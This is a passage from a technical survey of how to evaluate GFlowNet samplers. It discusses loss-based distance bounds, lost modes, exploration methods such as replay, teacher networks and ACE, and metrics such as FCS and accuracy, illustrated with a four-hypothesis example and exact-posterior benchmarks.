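The sampler that never goes right shows why the requirement on the reward is hard to verify. If the list contains only A and B, this sampler meets every other condition, but C and D hold 30 percent of the reward, and the list alone cannot be used to detect this. Lei and colleagues expect a modest list to capture most of the reward in typical applications. That seems plausible for their RNA task, where they raise the reward to the 20th power, which concentrates it on the best sequences. But a posterior based on few data may be spread over far more hypotheses than a list can hold.

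### From the average loss to a distance

Programmers usually have an average loss, taken during training over a chosen sampling distribution. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) notes that this distribution normally changes along with the sampler. The average can be small even if residuals are large on rarely sampled paths, so a bound based on it must account for the distribution the test samples from.

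Hu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over draws from p. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(target‖sampler) becomes large when the sampler neglects probable hypotheses, whereas KL(sampler‖target) becomes large when the sampler favours improbable ones. Hu and colleagues add the two together to obtain the symmetric KL divergence:

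J = sum over x of (p(x) − π(x)) × log(p(x)/π(x))

For the untrained sampler in the example, J is 0.23. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on total variation distance, TV ≤ √J / 2, which is 0.24 here. The true distance is 0.2.

The theorem for trajectory balance is

J ≤ d × √(κ × average squared residual).

Here d is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the target's, so it lies between 0 and 2. The coverage factor κ is the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of d to the probability that the test distribution gives that path. Its minimum is 1, which occurs when the test distribution gives each path a probability equal to its share of d.

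In the example, a test on the untrained sampler's own paths draws each of the four paths with probability 0.25, and the average squared residual is 0.286. The value of d is 0.4, and the paths to A and D each account for 37.5 percent of it, so κ is 0.375/0.25 = 1.5. The limit on J is therefore 0.4 × √(1.5 × 0.286) = 0.26, close to the true value of 0.23.

The proof has three parts:

1. It moves from hypotheses to paths. Two distributions over paths are at least as far apart as the distributions over hypotheses they lead to, because ignoring the route can only hide differences. *Generative Flow Networks* proves this data processing inequality for a large family of divergences.
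2. For any path, the logarithm of the sampler's probability divided by the target's equals the residual plus log(Z/Ẑ). This last term is the same for every path, so it cancels when we add the two KL divergences. What remains is the sum of the residuals, each multiplied by the difference between the two path probabilities.
3. The test distribution enters through a change of weights, which introduces κ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the average size of the residuals into the root of their average square.

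Only the spread of the trajectory balance residuals affects the sampler, because a wrong estimate of the total shifts them all equally. A tester can therefore subtract any constant from them before calculating the average.

A tester needs the correct path probabilities to calculate d and κ, but Hu and colleagues concede that the discrepancy distribution is infeasible to obtain in practice. Without it, the best general limit on d is 2. Suppose the average squared residual is 0.01. With perfect coverage, J is at most 2 × √0.01 = 0.2, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most 0.22. If κ is 10,000, the limit on J rises to 20 and the limit on the distance rises to 2.2, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The average squared residual would have to fall to one millionth to bring the distance limit back to 0.22.

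A factor of 10,000 is plausible. It arises if a path that accounts for a tenth of the discrepancy turns up only once in 100,000 test paths, as can happen when a sampler has lost a mode. The theorem also refers to the exact average over the test distribution. A tester who draws 1,000 paths will probably miss this one and underestimate the average. Unlike Lei and colleagues' certificate, this bound does not allow for such sampling error.

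For detailed balance and flow matching, the sums run over steps or states instead of whole paths, and the upper limit on d becomes twice the length of the longest path. The limit on J therefore grows in proportion to that length. If the longest path has 20 steps, the limit can be 20 times as large as for trajectory balance at the same average loss and coverage.

Lei and colleagues describe their results as the first to connect training losses with total variation distance. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier result, in a separate 2025 paper on generalization by Silva and colleagues. That result also uses an average and a penalty for poor coverage, but it requires the normalized target probabilities, and therefore Z.

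Losses from different papers may not be comparable, because the definitions vary. Lei and colleagues use the squared residual, and Hu and colleagues use half the squared residual. A loss of 0.01 on every path therefore means residuals of size 0.1 under Lei's definition and 0.14 under Hu's, and the limit 1 − exp(−2c) rises from 0.18 to 0.25. Yu's losses for detailed balance and trajectory balance differ more. They subtract 1 from the ratio of the flows and square the result, so a path that the sampler almost never takes adds at most 1 to the loss. A residual of −3 adds 9 to the squared-residual loss but only 0.9 to Yu's.

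### An imbalance that training cannot remove

A loss that has stopped falling may still be far from zero. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the parameters stop changing when the gradient vanishes. Hu and colleagues analyse what residuals can remain at that point.

A small change in the parameters alters many residuals at once, because the network uses the same parameters for many steps. The possible patterns of change form the tangent space. Hu and colleagues split the current residuals into a pattern in this space and a remainder at right angles to it, with angles defined by the test distribution. They call the remainder the tangent residual. The gradient is the average of each residual times its rate of change, and the tangent residual contributes zero to that average.

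If the graph network that cannot distinguish two building steps has to choose only between the hypotheses with rewards 4 and 8, it gives each a probability of 1/2, and training can adjust only the estimated total Ẑ. Raising Ẑ raises both residuals equally. If training samples both hypotheses equally often, the loss is lowest at Ẑ = 11.3, where the residuals are log(5.66/4) = 0.35 and log(5.66/8) = −0.35. Their average is zero, so the gradient vanishes and training stops. The average squared residual remains at 0.12, and the sampler remains at a distance of 0.17 from the target probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

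A tester can detect this imbalance by measuring the residuals, but not from the gradient. Clearly nonzero residuals with a near-zero gradient are reason to suspect the network's design rather than the length of training.

Hu and colleagues also use the split to bound the symmetric KL divergence. It is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to the size of the gradient and the other to the largest tangent residual, multiplied by √κ. Under further conditions on how training proceeds, the part that training can reduce shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates, while the part due to the tangent residual remains. Halving the reducible part therefore takes four times as many updates.

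If the network is a table with a separate entry for every flow or probability, the tangent residual is always zero. If coverage is adequate and the theorem's other conditions hold, a vanishing gradient then implies a correct sampler. Practical samplers use neural networks because such tables would be far too large. Hu and colleagues say that for these networks, their conditions on coverage, the geometry of the tangent space and the pace of change in training still need verification. They also note that a parameter change with no immediate effect on the residuals of tested paths may still alter those of untested paths.

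## Hypotheses the sampler never visits

In the example with rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, the sampler that almost never goes right passes a test on its own paths. Specifying the probability of going right shows how much the measured loss depends on which paths the tester draws.

### A branch taken once in a million

Suppose the sampler takes the right branch with probability one in a million and has learned a total of 7 instead of 10. It still divides the left branch 4 to 3 between A and B, and the right branch 2 to 1 between C and D. The residuals on the paths to A and B are −0.000001. On the path to C, trajectory balance compares 7 × 0.000001 × 2/3 with the reward of 2. The residual there is −13.0 and its square is 168, and the path to D gives the same values.

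Only one path in a million goes right, so the expected on-policy loss is 168 millionths, or about 0.00017. A tester is likely to measure even less. A sample of ten thousand paths has a 1 percent chance of including the right branch, and in the other 99 percent of tests the average loss is about 10^−12. Yet the sampler gives A and B practically all the probability, including the 0.3 that belongs to C and D, so its total variation distance from the scorer's posterior is 0.3. A tester who chose the four paths with equal probability would measure an average loss of 84.

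The loss can also fall while the error grows. The table shows a sampler drifting away from the right branch, with the estimated total always set to the value that minimizes the on-policy loss.

| Probability of going right | On-policy loss | Loss on uniformly chosen paths | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 18 | 0.299 |
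| 0.000001 | 0.00017 | 84 | 0.300 |

The on-policy loss peaks at 0.21, when the sampler goes right 4.5 percent of the time. The loss can fall towards zero if the sampler goes right either more or less often, but only one of these changes leads to the correct distribution.

### Why training may not repair the loss

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* finds the same two parts in the gradient. When the sampler generates its own training paths, changing its parameters alters both the residuals on those paths and which paths it draws. Standard training omits the second part because steering the sampler away from large residuals would lower the expected loss without correcting them. For the forward policy, the remaining part is twice the gradient of KL(sampler‖target), calculated over whole paths.

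In the example, this gradient always points towards the correct probability of 0.3. But each path contributes in proportion to its probability, so the right branch contributes very little to the gradient. With plain gradient descent on the log-odds of going right and a learning rate of 0.01, recovery would take about four million updates, even if every update used the exact average over all paths. If each update used 1,000 sampled paths instead, only about one update in a thousand would include the right branch.

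Some hypotheses can be almost out of a sampler's reach before training begins. If a hypothesis takes six steps to build and the untrained network picks each of them with probability 1/10, the sampler produces that hypothesis once in a million attempts. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) defines a sampler's reachable set as the hypotheses it produces with at least some minimum probability ε within a given number of steps. Reaching anything outside the set takes more than 1/ε paths on average, and the number of paths needed grows exponentially with the number of improbable steps. Larger batches help little, since the extra paths come from the same distribution. According to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), on-policy training lowers the loss on the modes that are easy to reach and makes the sampler visit them even more often.

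### The rings experiments

*Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a grid of 37 by 37 cells. The sampler starts at the centre and takes a fixed number of steps, moving one cell or staying put at each step. The reward is high on two rings around the centre, with radii of 3.6 and 14.4 cells. The outer ring is four times as long as the inner one, so it holds about 80 percent of the total reward.

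The sampler generated the training paths, with a random step replacing one step in ten on average. The trained sampler put most of its probability on one high-reward region and under-represented the more distant one. The researchers showed this by plotting the residuals for the inner and outer rings separately. A tester can do this only after learning that the outer ring exists.

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* gives figures for a slightly smaller version, with 31 by 31 cells, radii of 3 and 12, and the same level of noise. After 2,600 updates on batches of 1,024 paths, the sampler trained with trajectory balance had an estimated total variation distance of 0.639 from the target, averaged over four runs. A sampler that reproduced the inner ring perfectly and ignored the outer one would have a distance of about 0.8. The researchers estimated the distance by using the backward policy to sample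 ten paths back from each of the 961 end points, so the estimate included end points however rarely the sampler reached them.

Their own method, negative reinforce dynamics (NRD), reduced the distance to 0.110. NRD restores the missing part of the gradient with its sign reversed, so that training moves the sampler towards large residuals. It does this only where the residual is negative, which means the sampler takes the path too rarely. For a positive residual, the reversed term would reinforce a path the sampler already takes too often.

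In the one-in-a-million example, the extra term pulls the sampler to the right about 6.5 times as strongly as the standard gradient. But this pull is still proportional to the probability of going right, and it is absent from any batch without a right-hand path. The convergence proofs for NRD assume exact averages over all paths, so they don't cover a mode that never appears in a batch.

### Hidden rewards

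A network may assign sensible probabilities to hypotheses it never saw in training. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, using grids with nine high-reward regions. They randomly excluded about three quarters of the cells from training (48 of 64 on the smallest grid and 675 of 900 on the largest). They computed the sampler's distribution exactly and compared it with the target over all the cells, averaging over seven runs. Networks trained with detailed balance reconstructed the hidden parts slightly better than those trained with trajectory balance.

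The researchers also hid every cell beyond a certain path length. In one test, a network trained with detailed balance placed the hidden modes correctly. In another, it did worse on the cells furthest from those it had trained on. The nine regions form a regular pattern, so they are easier to extrapolate than the modes of most posteriors. The training loss doesn't show which outcome occurred, because it includes no residuals from the hidden cells.

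Krichel and colleagues also bound the average loss on paths from the target using the average loss on the sampler's own paths. But they assume the total Z is known, which rules out the error in the example. If the sampler there had to use the correct total of 10, the residuals on A and B would be 0.36 instead of almost zero, and a test on its own paths would reveal a fault.

Later theory has not removed the difficulty. Yu acknowledges that many of his bounds are asymptotic, meaning they describe the limit as the number of samples or updates grows, and that most of his analyses assume particular parametrizations or well-behaved rewards. He leaves finite-sample bounds to future work.

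### Noise, replay and local search

Much of the more recent work tries to reach missing modes during training by drawing some paths from sources other than the current sampler. A tester can measure residuals on the same paths, so each of these methods can also widen the test distribution.

The simplest way to reach such hypotheses is to take some steps at random. If each step is random with probability 0.1, the sampler in the example goes right 5 percent of the time, and the expected loss on the resulting paths is 8.4 instead of 0.00017. This works much less well for long constructions. Suppose a mode lies behind ten two-way choices, and the trained sampler almost always goes the wrong way at each of them. Random steps then produce the required direction with probability 0.05 at each choice, and at all ten with probability 10^−13. A completely random path would reach the mode once in 1,024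 attempts on average, so making one path in ten completely random is far better than making one step in ten random. But even completely random paths would almost never reach a mode behind a hundred such choices.

In *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared noise with other remedies on grids designed to mislead the sampler. Walls of very low reward surround the best cells, and a large area of moderate reward lies between them. The empirical distances below compare the sampler's distribution with the target and are scaled differently for each grid.

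| Source of training paths | Best cells found, 256 × 256 grid | Distance | Best cells found, 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 grid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler alone | 734 | 1.74 | 17 | 1.635 |
| With random steps | 673 | 1.75 | 24 | 1.634 |
| With replay of high rewards | 2,165 | 1.55 | 120 | 1.648 |
| With replay of large losses | 2,055 | 1.71 | 47 | 1.639 |
| With a teacher network | 2,453 | 0.94 | 247 | 1.634 |

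Noise made little difference on either grid. By the reward formula, the four-dimensional grid has 1,296 best cells, so even the teacher method found only 19 percent of them. Finding a mode during training also doesn't guarantee sampling it correctly afterwards: the teacher method found about fifteen times as many of these cells as the sampler alone, but the distance from the target hardly changed.

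Replay stores finished hypotheses and trains on them again. The program can take each stored hypothesis apart with the backward policy to draw a new path, however rarely the sampler would have produced that path. If the store contains C, taking C apart leads to the right junction and then to the start, and the first such path reveals the residual of −13. When samples from the target are available, some earlier methods use them in the same way.

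These backward paths are probably the most effective test of a suspected gap, but they can be used only if someone has already found C. Replay by itself covers only hypotheses that have already been found, and it can narrow the training distribution further. According to *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026), repeated training on a tiny part of the search space is one of two causes of mode collapse in GFlowNets built on language models. The other is that a reward given only at the end provides little guidance about individual steps.

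Local search looks for new hypotheses near the old ones. In *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023), the program removes the last few building steps with the backward policy and rebuilds them with the forward policy. By default, it continues from the new hypothesis if the reward is higher. The researchers call this exploration within a mode and rely on the ordinary sampler to find other modes.

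In the example, removing one step from A leads back to the left junction, from which the sampler can rebuild only A or B. Removing both steps leads back to the start, where it again goes right only once in a million attempts. The search also favours high rewards, but a high average reward is not evidence of good coverage. The sampler that has lost the right branch averages a reward of 3.57, while the correct distribution averages 3.

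### A second network sent where the errors are

The teacher in the table is a second GFlowNet, trained to produce hypotheses on which the main sampler has large residuals. Its reward is essentially the squared residual, multiplied by 20 if the main sampler produces the hypothesis too rarely, and by a further factor that favours high task rewards. In the example, the product of the first two factors is about 3,360 for C and D and almost zero for A and B. Unlike a replay store, the teacher can in principle generalize to hypotheses that have never been sampled, but only if they resemble hypotheses that had large residuals in its training.

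A task with 25 separate peaks shows how much the choice of test paths matters. Kim, Choi and colleagues averaged the logarithm of R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ) over two sets of paths. The average over the sampler's own paths is the evidence lower bound, and the average over paths from the target is the evidence upper bound. For a perfect sampler both equal log Z, which is 0 in this task. After on-policy training, the lower bound was −1.1 and the upper bound was 18.3. A sampler that reproduced a third of the target perfectly and missed the rest would also have a lower bound of −1.1, so the lower bound can be only slightly below 0 even when the sampler misses most of the target. With the teacher, the two bounds were −0.14 and 0.12. Calculating the upper bound requires draws from the target, which are available in this task.

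Dall'Antonia and colleagues argue that a teacher may keep returning to regions the main sampler has already learned well. Their alternative, adaptive complementary exploration (ACE), uses a second network designed to avoid those regions. ACE compares each hypothesis's reward with its flow, which is the main sampler's probability for that hypothesis times the sampler's estimate of the total reward. If the flow is below a set fraction of the reward (0.2 in the rings experiment), the hypothesis counts as under-allocated, and the second network samples only from under-allocated hypotheses.

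In the example, A and B receive their full flow, so the second network would produce only C and D. If it used the plain reward, its total would be 3. ACE weights the two sources of training paths by their totals, so 30 percent of the weight, equal to the missing share of the reward, would go to paths on the right.

On the rings, ACE fitted the target better than noise or a teacher. But when the second network used the plain reward and the threshold was 0.4 or more, the distance from the target often stayed close to its starting value. The researchers therefore use the reward to the power 0.25 for the rings, which flattens the differences between hypotheses.

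If both networks have collapsed onto the same set of hypotheses, the expected gradient provably pushes the second one out of it. The proof gives no useful minimum strength for this push, and with a standard output layer the push is about as small as the probability of leaving the set. If the main sampler is correct and the threshold is at most 1, the second network's total should be zero. However, a total near zero doesn't prove full coverage, because the second network may have missed the same mode as the main sampler.

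*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* compares these methods on the design of short antimicrobial peptides. The researchers drew 1,000 sequences from the main sampler, without noise, at the start and after every 100 updates. They counted the distinct sequences that passed a computer screen:

| Method | Distinct sequences found |
|---|---|
| NRD | 11,637 |
| ACE | 2,674 |
| Teacher network | 218 |
| Trajectory balance | 111 |

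The counts are geometric means over four runs, and ACE beat NRD in one of them. On four other sequence tasks, ACE found higher rewards on average than NRD. Research teams generally report that their own method does best, so the ranking is uncertain. The papers agree more clearly that a sampler trained on its own paths misses many modes.

Another approach is to train several samplers. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains them one after another, each on the modes that earlier ones missed. Younis and colleagues train up to 64 samplers in parallel, with a classifier that divides the reward of every hypothesis among them. In a crop-breeding-style search for good combinations of genes, 64 samplers that also exchanged paths found 39 percent of the 1,024 best solutions. On the same budget, independent samplers found 31 percent, and a conventional parallel setup, in which all copies share one policy, found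 20 percent. Samplers trained independently can all miss the same modes, so agreement among them is weak evidence of coverage. On a task with a few tiny, isolated modes, adding samplers didn't help any of the methods, because the modes were hard to reach at all.

### Why a search cannot prove that a mode is absent

Widening the test distribution improves the odds of finding a missing mode, but it can't show that nothing is missing. A tester could measure residuals on a billion paths and find that all are zero. Suppose we then choose a hypothesis where none of those paths ended and raise its reward to equal the sum of all the other rewards. The measured residuals are still zero because none of them depends on that reward, but the correct distribution now gives that hypothesis half its probability. If the sampler almost never produces it, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution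 and the correct one is about 0.5. The same argument applies to any finite set of test paths that leaves out at least one hypothesis, however they were generated.

To rule out such a case, the tester needs a limit on the rewards of hypotheses that no test path has reached. In Bayesian inference, if the scorer never returns a likelihood above 1, a hypothesis's reward can't exceed its prior probability, so the total reward of the unvisited hypotheses can't exceed their total prior probability. This limit is usually far too loose, because detailed data are improbable under almost any theory. Suppose the rewards of the visited hypotheses add up to one billionth. To guarantee that the unvisited ones hold less than 1 percent of the scorer's posterior, the tester would have to visit hypotheses covering all but about one part in a hundred billion of the prior.

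## Experiments where the right distribution can be computed

In a small space, a program can list every object, add up the rewards and calculate each object's correct probability. Researchers can then measure exactly how far a trained sampler is from its target. They can also see which measures that need less computation track that distance, which matters because only such measures are available in large spaces.

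### The benchmark tasks

| Task | Objects | Number of objects | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | cells of a 12 × 12 grid | 144 | high near the corners |
| Large grid | cells of a 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 grid | 160,000 | high near the corners |
| Evolutionary trees | family trees of 7 species | 10,395 | likelihood of the species' DNA |
| Causal graphs | networks of arrows among 5 variables | 29,281 | prior × likelihood of 100 observations |
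| Sequences | up to 12 letters from an alphabet of 4 | 22 million | random weights for letters and positions |
| Sets | 16 elements out of 32 | 601 million | a random weight for each element |

The large grid and the causal graphs follow the setup that *gfnx* (Tiapkin, Agarkov and colleagues, 2025) describes for its software library. Da Silva and colleagues use the other four tasks. Only the trees and the causal graphs have a Bayesian posterior as their target. The rewards in the other tasks are invented.

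To find the distance, a tester also needs the sampler's probability of each object, which is a sum over all the paths that lead to it. A sequence built from left to right has only one path. On a small grid, a program can start with probability 1 at the first state and pass it forward step by step. But a set of 16 elements has about 21 trillion building orders, and for objects with so many paths researchers often estimate the sum from a few backward paths:

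p(x) = average of P_F(τ) / P_B(τ | x), over paths τ drawn by taking x apart with the backward policy

Suppose the sampler reaches B by either of two routes, each with probability 0.15, while the backward policy chooses the left route with probability 2/3 and the right with 1/3. The ratios of sampler probability to backward probability are 0.225 and 0.45, and their average, weighted by the backward probabilities, is the correct 0.3. If the backward policy gave each route probability 1/2, both ratios would be 0.3 and a single path would be enough. The ratio is the same on every path to an object whenever the balance condition holds, so the estimate is most precise for well-balanced networks. Tiapkin and colleagues average over ten paths per object, which can give too low a value if the sampler mostly uses routes that the backward policy rarely picks.

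The alternative is to draw many samples and count them, which makes every sampler look worse than it is. On the large grid, Tiapkin and colleagues compare the target with the last 200,000 objects sampled in training. Even a perfect sampler would have a distance of about 0.11, calculated from the reward formula, because chance leaves some cells with too many samples and others with too few. They therefore plot a perfect sampler's score alongside those of the other samplers.

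Some papers report the average absolute difference per object instead of total variation distance. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) points out that this number shrinks as the space grows. On the large grid it cannot exceed 0.0000125, even for a sampler whose distribution does not overlap with the target.

### Flow consistency in subgraphs

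da Silva and colleagues propose a measure called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), which needs neither the full list of objects nor the total Z. The tester draws a small subset of objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities within the subset so that they sum to 1, and rescales the rewards in the same way. FCS is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over many subsets.

The untrained sampler in the four-hypothesis example gives A and D equal probability, so its rescaled probabilities on this pair are 0.5 and 0.5. The rewards of 4 and 1 rescale to 0.8 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.3. Averaging over all six pairs gives an FCS of 0.18, compared with a true distance of 0.2.

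The theorem behind FCS applies when the subsets have a fixed size of at least two and every subset of that size has a positive probability of being drawn. FCS is then zero exactly when the total variation distance is zero. When FCS is zero, any two objects in the same subset have sampler probabilities in the same ratio as their rewards. Every two objects share some subset, so this holds for all pairs and the whole distribution is correct. If the subset is the whole space, FCS equals the total variation distance.

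The theory is much weaker for imperfect samplers. With N objects and subsets of size β, FCS and the true distance differ by at most N/(2β) times the largest error in the probability of any subset. In the set task, which uses subsets of 128 objects, N/(2β) is 2.3 million, so the bound is informative only if no subset's probability is wrong by more than about 0.0000004. The bound also assumes that subsets are drawn in a way equivalent to taking one object from the sampler and the rest uniformly at random. Estimating FCS from 32 subsets, as the researchers do for sets, adds 0.43 to the bound at 95 percent confidence.

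The evidence for FCS therefore comes from experiments. da Silva and colleagues computed both measures for samplers of sets and of sequences. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank everything in the same order, was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. Computing FCS took as little as a thousandth of the time needed for the other measure.

The samplers they compared were fairly accurate, with true distances of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 for sets and 0.1 to 0.2 for sequences, so we can learn little from these correlations about a sampler that has lost a mode. The researchers take their subsets from the end points of batches of paths drawn from "a fixed policy". If that policy is the sampler, and the sampler has lost the right branch, the subsets contain only A and B. The sampler's probabilities for A and B are in the correct ratio of 4 to 3, so FCS is 0 while the true distance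 is 0.3. The subset of A and C would expose the error, because the sampler gives A almost all the probability when its share of the reward is two thirds, which makes the distance 1/3.

The theorem still holds here, because a sampler that goes right once in a million attempts gives every pair a positive probability. With pairs drawn from the sampler's own output, the exact value of FCS is about 0.0000006 instead of zero, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of samples.

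FCS and balance residuals differ in which other errors they detect. A wrong estimate of the total changes every residual but not the samples, so it does not affect FCS. Because FCS uses the rewards directly, it detects the errors that the residuals miss when terminal flows are free.

### Mode counts, top rewards and "accuracy"

Most papers use other measures, such as the number of modes found. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) computes the sampler's exact distribution on a 17 by 17 grid and counts a cell as found if it receives at least 10 percent of its correct probability. Other papers count the high-reward objects that turn up during training, or average the rewards of the best 100. Both describe the search during training rather than the finished sampler.

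*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* introduced a measure called accuracy, which is the average reward of the sampler's output divided by the average reward under the target, capped at 100 percent. In the example, the average reward under the target is 3. The table shows three of the measures for five samplers. A mode counts as found if the sampler gives it at least 10 percent of its correct probability.

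| Sampler | True TV | Modes found | Accuracy | FCS over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0 |
| Probability proportional to reward squared | 0.13 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.12 |
| Untrained (all equal) | 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 83% | 0.18 |
| Goes right 5% of the time | 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Right branch lost | 0.30 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 0.20 |

All five samplers find A, the best hypothesis, so a measure based on the top reward could not separate them. Only the untrained sampler has an accuracy below 100 percent, although two others are further from the target. An accuracy clearly below 100 percent proves an error, because a correct sampler would reach the target average. But a sampler can reach 100 percent and still be wrong, for example by always returning A.

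Accuracy has problems besides the cap. A sampler that always returned B would have an average reward of exactly 3, but its distance from the target would be 0.7. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* uses a related measure without the cap, the target's average log-reward minus the sampler's, and describes it as never negative and zero only for a perfect match. This is incorrect, because the difference is −0.24 for the sampler that has lost the right branch.

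In *Local Search GFlowNets*, Kim and colleagues use accuracy as evidence of closeness to the target. On one of their molecule tasks, trajectory balance already reached 100 percent accuracy without local search, so accuracy could not rise further. On three RNA tasks, local search raised accuracy from 33, 22 and 33 percent to 87, 57 and 76 percent. Those samplers had clearly been producing too many low-reward sequences, and local search reduced that error. But because local search favours high rewards, it could also make a sampler produce too many high-reward sequences, which accuracy would not detect.

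### Two wrong samplers with perfect scores

da Silva and colleagues tested the usual measures on samplers they knew to be wrong. They trained forward-looking and LED-GFlowNets without fixing the terminal flows, which leaves the final distribution undetermined even at zero loss. For comparison, they trained an ordinary GFlowNet with trajectory balance. The tasks were sets, bags (8 items of up to 16 kinds, with repeats allowed) and DNA sequences of length 10, with laboratory measurements of binding to a yeast protein as rewards. They left the forward-looking variant out of the DNA task because partial sequences have no obvious score.

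| Accuracy (%) | Forward-looking, free terminal flow | LED, free terminal flow | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100 | 100 | 93.7 |
| Bags | 100 | 100 | 81.4 |
| DNA sequences | – | 100 | 97.0 |

The wrong variants also found more modes and higher top rewards during training. Only FCS ranked trajectory balance as the most accurate. The perfect scores mean that the variants' average rewards were at least as high as the target's, so their free terminal flows probably favoured high-reward objects. The loss does not require this, and the results varied widely between runs.

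The mistake had already affected published results. *Learning Energy Decompositions for Partial Inference of GFlowNets* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2023) introduced the LED variant as a method that can preserve the optimal policy, and tested it on problems including sets and bags. According to da Silva and colleagues, the main author confirmed by email that the code for the set task did not fix the terminal flow, but said the remaining experiments were correct. The set code was based on code from the earlier forward-looking paper.

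*Signal from Structure* (2026) later used FCS as a substitute for total variation distance when comparing methods that learn partly from upper bounds on the reward. One version, more biased towards objects with high upper bounds, sometimes had a lower FCS than the less biased original. FCS alone cannot show whether this was a real improvement or whether the chosen subsets missed an error.

### An error that the residuals do reveal

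da Silva and colleagues also trained a standard graph network on four small tasks in which it cannot tell two building steps apart. Each task starts from a graph with eight nodes in which every node has three neighbours. The sampler adds one edge, and the two possible results have rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The network gives each result probability 0.5, and the error stayed at 0.4 throughout training.

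Even with the best estimate of the total, the average squared residual is 1.2, so the training loss would reveal the failure. The failure would not show up in the mode count, because the better graph receives more than half of its correct probability.

The error disappeared when the network also received a description of the graph that each action would produce. This requires extra computation proportional to the number of possible next steps.

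Exact distances also show that the weighting of the residuals affects how well they guide training. On the trees and the sets, samplers reached the target faster when each detailed balance residual was weighted by one over the number of finished objects reachable from that step than when all residuals had equal weight. On the sequences and the small grid, this weighting made little difference. The opposite weighting slowed training considerably in the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

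### Comparisons with an exact posterior

Bayesian structure learning is the test closest to the intended use in inference. The hypotheses are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, and the arrows may not form a cycle. For each of 20 random networks of five variables, *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) generated 100 observations, scored all 29,281 possible graphs and normalized the scores to get the exact posterior.

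The paper compares the sampler's probabilities with the exact ones for three kinds of feature, rather than for whole graphs: an arrow from one variable to another, a directed path between two variables, and membership of a variable's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and the children's other parents). The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly, and the paper concludes that the sampler approximates the posterior over graphs very accurately.

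The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose the exact posterior gives probability 1/2 to a graph with two arrows, 1 → 2 and 3 → 4, and 1/2 to a graph with no arrows. A sampler that produces a graph with only the first arrow half the time and a graph with only the second arrow the other half would match every feature probability exactly. But it would never produce either of the correct graphs, so its total variation distance from the posterior would be 1.

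Tiapkin and colleagues close this gap for five variables by comparing the distributions over all 29,281 graphs. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero only for identical distributions, and in the example with two arrows it would be log 2, its maximum. The divergence fell during training with both their library and an older one, but the older library took almost the full 48 hours allowed to reach the same level.

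Enumeration soon becomes impossible, since six variables allow 3.8 million graphs and twenty allow about 10^72. For twenty variables, *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* compares the samples with the graph that generated the data. This differs from comparing them with the correct posterior, which may give that graph little probability when there are only 100 observations. A sampler could even come closer to the true graph than the posterior does.

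Exact probabilities for single arrows can still be computed for graphs of intermediate size. Earlier researchers had calculated them by dynamic programming for data on 11 proteins. Each method's score is the chance that it gives an arrow in the biologists' reference graph a higher probability than a pair with no arrow there. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and an MCMC method 0.665. If all three used the same prior and likelihood, the GFlowNet's arrow probabilities must differ noticeably from the exact ones, unlike in the tests with five variables.

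### From small targets to large ones

Failure on a small target is evidence of problems on larger ones, because free terminal flows or indistinguishable actions can still cause errors in a larger space. Success on a small target is weaker evidence about larger ones. *Generative Flow Networks* recommends testing accuracy on small problems, although GFlowNets are designed for spaces where Z can't be calculated.

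For some larger tasks, only part of the right distribution is known. *Your GFlowNet Secretly Learns an Optimal Transport Plan* (2026) samples permutations, for which a formula gives the exact probability that a given number of elements stay in place. Comparing this probability with the sampler's output can prove that the sampler is wrong, but not that it is right. For instance, the untrained sampler in the example gives "A or D" the correct probability of 0.5, but its distribution is still at a distance of 0.2 from the right one.

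Tiapkin and colleagues use strings of 120 bits with 60 modes chosen in advance. They measure the correlation between the sampler's log-probabilities and the log-rewards on 7,200 strings, made by flipping bits in every mode. The test therefore covers even modes the sampler has lost, which is possible only because the experimenters chose the modes. For larger evolutionary trees, they calculate the correlation on 32 trees drawn from the sampler itself, so the test can again miss lost modes. The correlation would also be perfect for a sampler whose probabilities were proportional to the square of the reward.

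Training on a small target also covers the space far more densely than training on a large one could. One million training paths amount to about 6,900 per cell on the 12 by 12 grid, and still about six per cell on the large grid. Such experiments mainly test whether a network can learn rewards it has seen, and provide little evidence about hypotheses it has never visited.

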